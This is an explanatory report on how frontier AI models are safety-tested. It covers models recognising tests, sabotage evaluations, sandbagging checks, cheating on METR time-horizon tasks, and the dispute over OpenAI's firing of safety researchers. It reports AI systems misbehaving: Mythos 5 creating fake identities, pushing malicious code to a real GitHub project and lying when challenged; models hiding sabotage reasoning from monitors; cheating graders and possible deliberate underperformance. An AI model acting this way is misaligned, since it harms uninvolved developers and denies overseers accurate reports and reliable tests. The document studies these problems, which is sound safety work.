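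OpenAI had revealed in July that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. It let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examine internal records of the breach. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. Two of the three researchers had helped investigate the breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

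Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details of what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

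Balesni similarly wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, and denied ever sharing any. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They feared that the dismissals had discouraged their former colleagues from speaking openly, and urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers.

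OpenAI rejected this version of events. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company was no more specific than that. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. The company said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and remained committed to outside evaluation.

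The public evidence does not settle who is right. Korbak's job required him to talk to METR, but he could still have broken a rule about what to share or how to share it. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the details of a personnel case, but those reasons do not explain why it would withhold them from Korbak himself, if his account is accurate. Either way, other employees do not know what their colleagues were dismissed for, so they may become more cautious and tell outside testers less than the rules allow.

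Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI has not cut METR off. On November 16, it signed agreements for embedded assessments with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge, which thezvi understood as a promise of employee-level access.

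METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI tests its models' behaviour, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers.

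Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether models have tried to do so in tests or internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

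The rule about conversations protects OpenAI from having rumours published as findings. It also gives the company some control over what Apollo can report from OpenAI's staff, who may be the only people who know where to look for a problem. thezvi also objected that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. OpenAI said it was trying to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and described the agreements as a first phase. It plans a second project with Transluce in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions.

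## Why can a deceptive model pass its safety tests?

Deeper access helps testers only if the model behaves the same way during tests as it does elsewhere. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well during the test and differently afterwards. Its test results would then look the same as those of a model that always behaves well. Researchers call the ability to distinguish a test from real use "evaluation awareness."

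A model can spoil a test's result by recognizing that it is being tested. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model would sabotage research on AI safety. Waiting to see what it does inside a real company would be slow and dangerous, so the tester invents an employer, a colleague with a request, and software tools whose output another AI model makes up during the test. The tested model reads all this as text, and it may notice that a tool is suspiciously convenient or that the colleague does not write like a busy engineer. If it concludes that it is in a test and does honest work for that reason, the tester will correctly record no sabotage but learn almost nothing about what the model would do if it thought the job was real.

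A deceptive model can pass its safety tests without having a long-term plan. Its training may have taught it to be careful in situations that look like tests. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, if it assumes that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 transcripts of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, such as coding sessions and chats that people had made public. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about it, for example whether someone needed the output for a practical task or only wanted to measure the model. The model's score for that transcript was the share of its answers that pointed to a test.

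The researchers summarised these scores using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

The 12 models' scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Li and colleagues found that the newest model in each closed family (one whose developer keeps the weights private) scored highest. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. Anthropic's rose the most, but that comparison is between Haiku, a small model, and the much larger Opus, so size may explain part of the gain. Four models with downloadable weights scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

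The finding that all 12 models beat chance is more reliable than their ranking. Even when every transcript came from real use, all the models rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. This effect accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores and could change which model came out ahead. A fixed set of questions, chosen because it worked well on one model, could also lower another model's AUROC by up to 0.08, which is more than the gap between OpenAI's oldest and newest models in the study. The researchers therefore chose questions separately for each model, but the scores given here do not correct for who wrote the transcripts.

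"Recognising a test" can also mean different things, because a task can look useful and still look like part of a benchmark. When GPT-5.4 was asked about the motive for tasks from two benchmarks built from realistic work, it almost never answered that the motive was to measure performance. But when asked where the same transcripts came from, it nearly always said a test.

Some apparent test awareness may only be recognition of how benchmark questions are laid out. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 smaller models with downloadable weights. On a standard set of chats, 24 did better than chance at telling tests from real requests, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714. The researchers then used prompts in which some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The best score fell to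 0.622, and several models that had done well dropped to about chance. These models had mostly been relying on layout, which testers can change.

### From recognising a test to acting on it

All these scores measure how well models spot tests when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit, because a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers have tested. A model that can spot a test may also never consider whether it is in one while it works, or may consider it without changing its behavior.

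The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 show how much the two can differ. Anthropic published the institute's figures, which compare the model with its predecessors, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test without prompting | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked the test out of two conversations when asked | 62% | 72% | 80% |
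| Identified a single conversation as a test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned testing least often but was the best at recognising it. A tester who counted only these mentions would have thought the problem was shrinking. Anthropic also found that the model often recognised tests without saying so.

Other models more often raise the possibility in their reasoning that they are being tested. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. The rate was highest in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with great autonomy or discovering unethical information, where testers most want to see natural behaviour.

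There is some evidence that models behave more cautiously when they suspect a test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave Qwen3-32B 55 harmful requests, 500 times each, choosing the requests that had most often led the model to mention testing. The model refused 79.8% of the time when its reasoning raised the idea that the user was testing its safety, 42.6% when it raised the idea of a skills test, and 34.7% when it mentioned no test. The suspected purpose of the test therefore seemed to matter more than suspicion of a test alone.

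These are correlations, and a blatantly harmful request might prompt both suspicion and refusal. The gap remained large, at 73.6% versus 38.8%, when the researchers gave every request equal weight. They also inserted sentences about testing into the model's reasoning to test whether this changed its answers, but the paper contradicts itself on the direction of the effect.

Nayan and colleagues found mixed evidence that models behave better when they think they are being tested. They gave 35 models the same harmful requests under different framings. With no added framing, the models complied 18.0% of the time on average. Telling them that a grader would assess the answer cut this to 13.2%, but telling them that the situation was real cut it further, to 12.2%. The researchers also examined 15 links between measures of awareness and its effects, and only one was statistically significant. Models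 that were better at detecting tests tended to be less resistant to changes in framing.

### Suppressing the awareness

Anthropic tried to measure the effect directly by weakening Opus 4.6's internal signs of awareness. Its researchers gave the model pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other real use, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They subtracted one recording from the other to get a pattern that roughly represented "this is a test". They then reduced that pattern while the model worked, about as strongly as they could without garbling its output. They did this with four patterns from different kinds of prompts. As a control, they also used patterns from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and one leaving it.

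In Anthropic's automated audit, an AI model puts the tested model through many invented situations. Suppressing one of the four patterns, which came from contrasting a simulated test conversation with an ordinary one, made a clear difference in this audit. Opus 4.6 mentioned testing less and misbehaved moderately more. Its rate of misbehaviour rose above that of the unaltered Opus 4.5 but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5. The largest increases were in cooperating with users' misuse and following harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. Self-preservation and unprompted deception of users increased less.

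In three more extreme tests, the model had a chance to sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or blackmail someone. It almost never did, whichever pattern the researchers suppressed. It also remained unwilling to help mislead users.

This is encouraging, but the method removed only part of the awareness. Anthropic trained another model to describe activations in words and used it to look for suspicion that Opus 4.6 had not expressed. In the blackmail test, signs of unexpressed suspicion were very common before the suppression and still fairly common after it. Opus 4.6 may therefore have declined to blackmail anyone while still believing the scenario was a test.

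The increase in misuse also has more than one possible explanation. Opus 4.6 may help with more harmful requests in real use than the ordinary tests suggest. Or, as Anthropic points out, wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model spots someone trying to misuse it. This would then protect real users too, and the researchers would have disabled a working safeguard.

### Why Apollo gave no verdict

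Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it might be in a test. In a joint summary, Apollo and Anthropic advised readers not to count Apollo's work as evidence for or against the model's alignment (roughly, whether the model pursues the aims its developer intended).

Apollo found nothing serious and could have reported that, which would have sounded reassuring. Its caution makes sense because a well-behaved model and a model that behaved well only for testers would both have produced that result.

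Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote at the time that it was becoming harder to tell a model that is "genuinely aligned" from one "merely responding to the test". *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes him and also quotes Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who was replying to a more alarmed reader. Krier thought the most likely explanation was that test set-ups share language and components that any capable model would recognise, and he expected models to act differently in an artificial setting. The results for smaller models support his explanation, since those models often relied on format. But a tester who sees good behaviour in a recognisable set-up still does not know what the model would do elsewhere, whether or not it meant to mislead anyone.

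### What recognition does to the numbers

Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of real cases but always behaves well when it recognises a test, which it does 90% of the time. Testers will see misbehaviour in only 1% of the remaining tenth of runs, so they will observe a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the real rate.

If a model's true rate of misbehaviour is *p*, and it behaves well in the fraction *r* of tests that it detects, the observed rate is *p*(1 − *r*). The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*(1 − *r*))^*n*.

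| Share of tests the model spots | Misbehaviour testers observe | Chance of a clean record in 1,000 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.004% | About 300 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 37% | About 3,000 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 90% | About 30,000 |
| All | 0% | 100% | No number is enough |

If this model could not tell when it was being tested, 1,000 runs would almost certainly expose it. If it recognizes nine tests in ten, it has a better than one-in-three chance of passing all 1,000. If it recognizes every test, extra testing time does not help.

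The same arithmetic limits what a tester can conclude from good results. After 1,000 clean runs, a tester could normally be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehavior was below about 0.3%. If the model spots 90% of tests, the tester can only rule out rates above about 3% with the same confidence.

The example is deliberately severe. In the British tests, Opus 4.6 identified a single conversation as a test 45.5% of the time. If a model spotted tests at that rate and always behaved well when it did, testers would need about 550 runs instead of 300. But the formula assumes that the model spots tests at random. It may recognise every version of one scenario and no version of another. Testers would then learn nothing by repeating the first scenario.

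A model could also pass by misbehaving so rarely that a test is unlikely to catch it. Anthropic tried to measure whether Opus 4.6 could do this, avoiding harmful actions in testing but completing them in real use. The model performed clearly below its ability, so Anthropic had little confidence in the results, and it had no other test of this skill ready.

### Testing for sabotage of safety research

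UK AISI has put the most work into making one such test believable. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. The models acted as research assistants inside an AI company, where sabotage could make later models less safe. A typical task might be to prepare training data that would make another model less inclined to preserve itself. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether a user was present, and whether the research would change the tested model itself.

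The institute built on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which a second AI model plays the user and makes up the software tools' responses. The institute found the simulated scenes often unconvincing, so it studied how Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, works and copied its tools and pattern of requests.

It then checked whether the models could tell the resulting tests from real use. On ordinary tasks based on the institute's own use of Claude Code, they mostly could not. When asked which of two transcripts came from a test, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But on the sabotage scenarios, they still identified the tests at high rates. In their reasoning, they often mentioned that the situation was more sensitive and had higher stakes than ordinary work.

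Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish awareness caused by an unrealistic environment from awareness caused by the task itself. Better software largely fixed the first kind. The second may be unavoidable, because companies probably don't yet give AI models many of the high-stakes jobs that the tests portray.

None of the four models clearly sabotaged the research. An AI grader flagged a few cases, but human reviewers checked a sample and found only false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, usually because they objected to the purpose of the research. Open refusals are inconvenient for safety researchers but, unlike sabotage, they are visible.

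The early Opus 4.5 said it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but the institute could not read its chain of thought, so that result is weak evidence that it didn't suspect a test.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that in a later round of 297 scenarios, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 also attempted no sabotage of their own accord. When asked, all four could reliably tell the scenarios from real use.

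This time, the institute added a test that placed each model partway through a task, with a record of earlier reasoning and actions that showed an intention to sabotage the work. The test could therefore measure whether a model would continue sabotage without depending on it choosing to start. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 never. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued and the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage, its visible work hid what its reasoning revealed, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

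Models are rarely in the middle of someone else's sabotage, so these rates do not predict what they would do in ordinary work. UK AISI is also unsure why Mythos Preview hid its actions so much more often. But the models did differ on this test, although all of them had scored zero on the ordinary version.

### The attack on a real software project

In July 2026, a UK AISI test of hacking ability turned up serious deception, which it was not designed to detect. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated computer networks, where the models had to find a protected piece of data. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and left the internet connection open so that the models could download tools.

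The tests set off a security alarm on July 28. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, Claude Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that coincidental matches in keywords and internet addresses had led the model to two developers with no connection to the test. When another GitHub user called the code malicious, the model denied wrongdoing, then replaced the code with a new version of the attack while claiming to have corrected an honest mistake.

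A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm. The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took its unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs.

UK AISI accepted part of the blame. It had not thought it necessary to tell the models to keep away from real people, and an error in the set-up sometimes made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. But nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, and in some runs it behaved this way even when it had everything it needed.

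It is harder to establish what Mythos 5 believed. In reasoning that iTnews quotes, it judged it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", but it seems to have wrongly concluded that the developers were part of the test. This looks like the opposite of a model behaving well because it spots a test, since Mythos 5 correctly recognised that it was in a test but behaved badly.

Later experiments make it difficult to dismiss the attack as a misunderstanding. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports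 that the model continued even after the institute had told it that the target was a real person with no part in the test. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5.

They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is in a simulation should not carry the same weight, because that suspicion may be the only reason it behaved well.

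Kumari reports that in Anthropic's own replays, which restarted the task from a particular point in the original transcript, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of runs, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. According to eWeek, Anthropic also found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with the newer Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5.

In the British replays, newer Claude models also attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they more often said that they were in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from greater awareness of the test. Both may have contributed, and researchers cannot separate the two explanations from the replays alone. Better training should make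 the newer models safer in real use as well, but any improvement that came from test awareness may not carry over.

### Learning to please the grader

Training could produce models that look better in tests than they are in use. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts, and those scores determine its rewards. Developers hope the model learns to do what users want. It could instead learn to work out what will score well and do that, which earns the same reward as long as the grader gives high scores to what users want. Researchers call this reward-seeking.

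Training of this kind can at least make a model think about being tested. In a 2026 Apollo Research publication, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya reported that "metagaming" reasoning emerged in OpenAI's o3 purely from reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities. Li and colleagues cite this finding as an example of evaluation awareness, but it does not establish that o3 was trying to please its grader.

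A model that sought reward would have reason to behave well in a safety test, because the test closely resembles a graded task. Its good behaviour would therefore be weak evidence of how it would act when it thought nobody was grading.

Testers can try to catch deception by reading the model's chain of thought, but models do not always put the relevant thoughts there. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful secret one without alerting a weaker AI model that monitors it. Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6. Partly as a result, Opus 4.6 completed the harmful task undetected in 18% of runs when it reasoned at length, significantly more than earlier models. Anthropic had told the model to be secretive, so the test measures its ability to hide something, not whether it would do so without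 being told. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker check on the most advanced models.

### Reasons to trust the tests more

Nobody has shown that a released model has coherent hidden goals that it pursues whenever it thinks it is unobserved. Anthropic looked for such goals in Opus 4.6 with several methods, including having the model write text outside its usual role as an assistant, and found no evidence of them. A model with hidden goals would have to conceal them from all these methods to go undetected. Deception is possible in principle, but that does not make it likely in a given model.

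Anthropic also checked Opus 4.6 for sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. It had another model look for signs of this in 1,000 random transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities. Staff checked the suspicious ones and found no explicit case. They also looked at about 200 tasks for sudden drops in performance during training, which might occur if a model learned to hide a skill. Eight tasks had such a drop. Anthropic could explain six, for instance by refusals or a quirk in how the model handled short texts, and thought the other two were probably harmless variation.

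Anthropic still thinks that subtle, unspoken sandbagging could easily escape these checks. As another safeguard, thezvi suggests comparing a model's results across closely related skills. A model that does well on harmless biology but oddly badly on dangerous biology should attract attention. To avoid this, it would have to hide a whole cluster of abilities convincingly, which is harder than deliberately failing one test.

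The Mythos 5 incident also supports testing in one respect. A model behaved very badly under test, and testers found out before anyone was harmed. A model that always hid its worst behaviour from testers would not have misbehaved there. But the alarm came from the institute's general security monitoring, and the misbehaviour was discovered partly because the test accidentally reached the real world.

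Tests built from real usage can reduce the problem further. Li and colleagues describe a method that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025. Testers take a real conversation, remove the AI's last reply and have a new model write its own. Because the model is responding to a real person's request, it has fewer artificial details to notice. UK AISI's copy of Claude Code relies on a similar idea, and models from late 2025 could barely distinguish its ordinary tasks from real work. Developers have records of far more real conversations than outside testers do, so they can use such methods more easily.

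Real usage offers few examples of the rare, high-stakes situations that worry testers most. Souly and colleagues offer a partial answer. If the tasks in a test match those a model meets in real use, a task that makes the model suspicious in the test should make it equally suspicious in real use, so the test would still be a reasonable guide to its behaviour. Mythos 5 gives this argument some support, because it treated real people as part of a simulation while in contact with real developers. This also means that a model may someday do real damage because it believes it is in a test.

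## Why have tests of dangerous abilities stopped giving clear answers?

A model's hidden tendencies matter less if it lacks the skill to do serious harm, so many pre-release tests try to show that a model could not do something dangerous even if it tried. This was easy to show for weaker models, which failed the tests. By 2026 the leading models were passing many of these tests, sometimes by cheating, and developers had to look for other evidence.

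To rule out a dangerous ability, a developer describes it, chooses tasks that any model with the ability should manage, and sets a pass mark. If a model scores below the mark, the developer concludes that it lacks the ability. For example, Anthropic reasoned that a model unable to do most of a set of small research projects could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company.

This reasoning doesn't apply when a model passes. The model may still be unable to do the job, which takes longer than the test and comes with vaguer instructions, so a pass is only a reason for the developer to look more closely.

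Some invented numbers show how such a test loses its value. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the test 95% of the time, and a harmless one 10% of the time. A fail would then lower the developer's estimate to about 0.6%, and a pass would raise it to about 51%. But once harmless models have improved enough to pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the estimate only to about 10.5%.

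### When models pass almost everything

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a standard set of hacking challenges, with 30 attempts at each challenge. Anthropic concluded that its hacking tests could no longer track progress, and its staff had seen the model show skills that the tests did not measure. The model solved only five of the seven challenges in one group, which involved breaking into insecure software on a remote computer. Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for hacking, so the company did not need these tests to justify the release, but it added safeguards against misuse.

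Saturation was a bigger problem for the AI research threshold, which a model crosses if it can fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests Anthropic had built to rule out that ability.

| Task | Pass mark | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Make low-level AI code run faster | 100 times faster | 190 times (427 with experimental tools) |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
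| Small research projects, combined score | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex cases | 90% correct | 66% |

Anthropic estimated that the compiler's complex cases would take a person 40 hours, so the model still had limits. But it decided that most of these tests no longer helped rule out the danger, and it relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees described earlier.

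The survey asked 16 people whether the model, with three months of work on its tools, would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. At first, 11 answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted all five who said yes, because some of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this. Anthropic found that each had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported the result as none out of 16.

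The five who said yes may well have misunderstood the question. But Anthropic described no similar check on the 11 who said no, so checking could only lower the number of positive answers. The company also hadn't set in advance how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold.

Employees can still notice things that a fixed test misses. Anthropic's staff reported that Opus 4.6 struggled to manage week-long tasks with ordinary ambiguity and to revise its plans when it learned something new. Anthropic also reviewed how staff used the model and found many real tasks it failed that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These observations are better evidence than the vote because they identify specific things the model could not do.

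Human trials gave a clearer answer in biology, though they were hard to compare. In one trial, PhD-level experts used the model to plan a difficult virology procedure. Their plans averaged 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic would have been concerned by an average below 1.8, and the result was also above its earlier, more cautious limit of 4.5. Plans made with the older Opus 4.5 averaged fewer failures, at 5.6, but that group had four days instead of three, so the trial does not show that the newer model was less helpful.

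### Measuring the pace of research instead

Anthropic said its conclusion about Opus 4.6's ability to do AI research was more tenuous than for any earlier model. It prepared a report on sabotage risk partly so that it would not have to depend on judging that the model lacked an ability. The report would argue that the company had kept the risk of sabotage low enough even if the model had that ability.

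Anthropic later changed the threshold itself. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), under the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic asks whether its models are improving, or will soon improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to, say, more computing power.

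Later system cards therefore estimate the pace of progress. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at no less than 1.5 times the earlier pace, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times. METR ran five tasks on Opus 5.5 before its release, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

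METR's own November estimate was higher, at about 1.9 times, because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8, so the pace could be above or below the threshold. Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its study, thought Anthropic had already met it.

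The pace of progress has no maximum score, unlike a fixed set of tasks, but it is still hard to measure. METR warned that the index behind its figure covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. It also warned that progress may have been unusually slow in the years it used for comparison. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

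### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

A test result can also be unclear because testers cannot agree on what counts as a pass. METR had this problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It does not measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

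METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. It records how often the model succeeds and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon *h* is the task length at which the probability of success is one half.

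METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits bugs in the test software or uses methods the task does not allow. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
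| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because the longest tasks have the most influence on where the model's estimated success rate falls to 50%. If cheating counts as failure, the model fails many of these tasks, and the rate reaches 50% near the top of METR's range of task lengths. If cheating counts as success, there are so few failures that the rate reaches 50% only far beyond METR's longest tasks. The resulting estimate, nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, is therefore an extrapolation. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks, so the upper limit of the middle estimate is more than five years of full-time work.

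Each way of scoring the cheating runs also rests on a different assumption about what the model could have done without cheating. Counting them as failures gives too low a figure if the model could have solved some of those tasks properly, while counting them as successes credits the model with skills it may not have. Leaving them out would be fair only if the model cheated about equally often on tasks it could solve and tasks it could not. METR noted that the wording of its instructions may affect how often a model cheats, and it considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

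The test was already near its limit before GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it cannot. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence for setting an upper limit on its horizon.

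METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that the model met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based these judgments on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI abilities.

The trend seems more stable than the individual scores. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. This supports METR's use of the trend to judge what a new model can probably do. However, the trend cannot rule out that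 a particular model has jumped ahead of it, which is the case a safety test most needs to catch.

### Looking for deliberate failure

A model's score can be too high because of cheating or too low because of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Sandbagging is the greater problem when evaluators want to rule out a danger, because only a low score can rule one out, and a low score may be deliberate. A score near 100% leaves little room for sandbagging.

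Testing a "helpful-only" version of the model deals with ordinary refusals, but deliberate failure is harder to find. In the Anthropic review described above, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded 1,000 Opus 4.6 transcripts from the final model, a helpful-only version and two partly trained versions. It checked for refusals, deliberate errors and unusually unhelpful work, and for any sign that the model had considered them. A researcher reviewed every transcript with a sandbagging score above zero, and any that Sonnet 4.5 rated moderately concerning for another reason.

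Anthropic's other check looked for sudden drops in performance during training. It flagged a task when a weak result from an earlier version of the model (the 30th percentile of its scores) beat a strong result from a later one (the 70th percentile). Anthropic could not fully explain the drops in two of the eight flagged tasks, both of which concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

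Anthropic acknowledged that these checks could easily miss subtle, unspoken sandbagging. It thought current models were unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes revealing their intention, but expected the concern to grow as models became more capable. The comparison across training would also miss a model that had hidden a skill since the first version tested, because its score would never drop.

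Anthropic also looked inside the model for signs of sandbagging on a set of biology questions and found none. But those questions were not among the tests it used to decide whether the model had crossed a dangerous threshold.

### Using a model to repair its own tests

Developers increasingly need AI to run their tests, because the tests are complex and produce more text than people can read. Anthropic's staff, short of time, used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it and to analyse the results.

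A model with bad aims could use such work to alter a grader so that it marked correct answers as wrong, or to explain away a worrying result. Anthropic also described a danger that requires less planning by the model, which is that staff on tight schedules may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

Anthropic judged the risk low because of its training methods and the lack of any evidence of bad aims. Tampering also probably did not change the decision on AI research, because the model scored high on Anthropic's automated tests in that area, when a model trying to look weak would be expected to score low, and the company did not rely on those tests to rule out the danger.

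That is less reassuring for future models. If Anthropic builds harder tests that a model can fail, the company will want to rely on low scores again, and it will then matter who repaired the grader.

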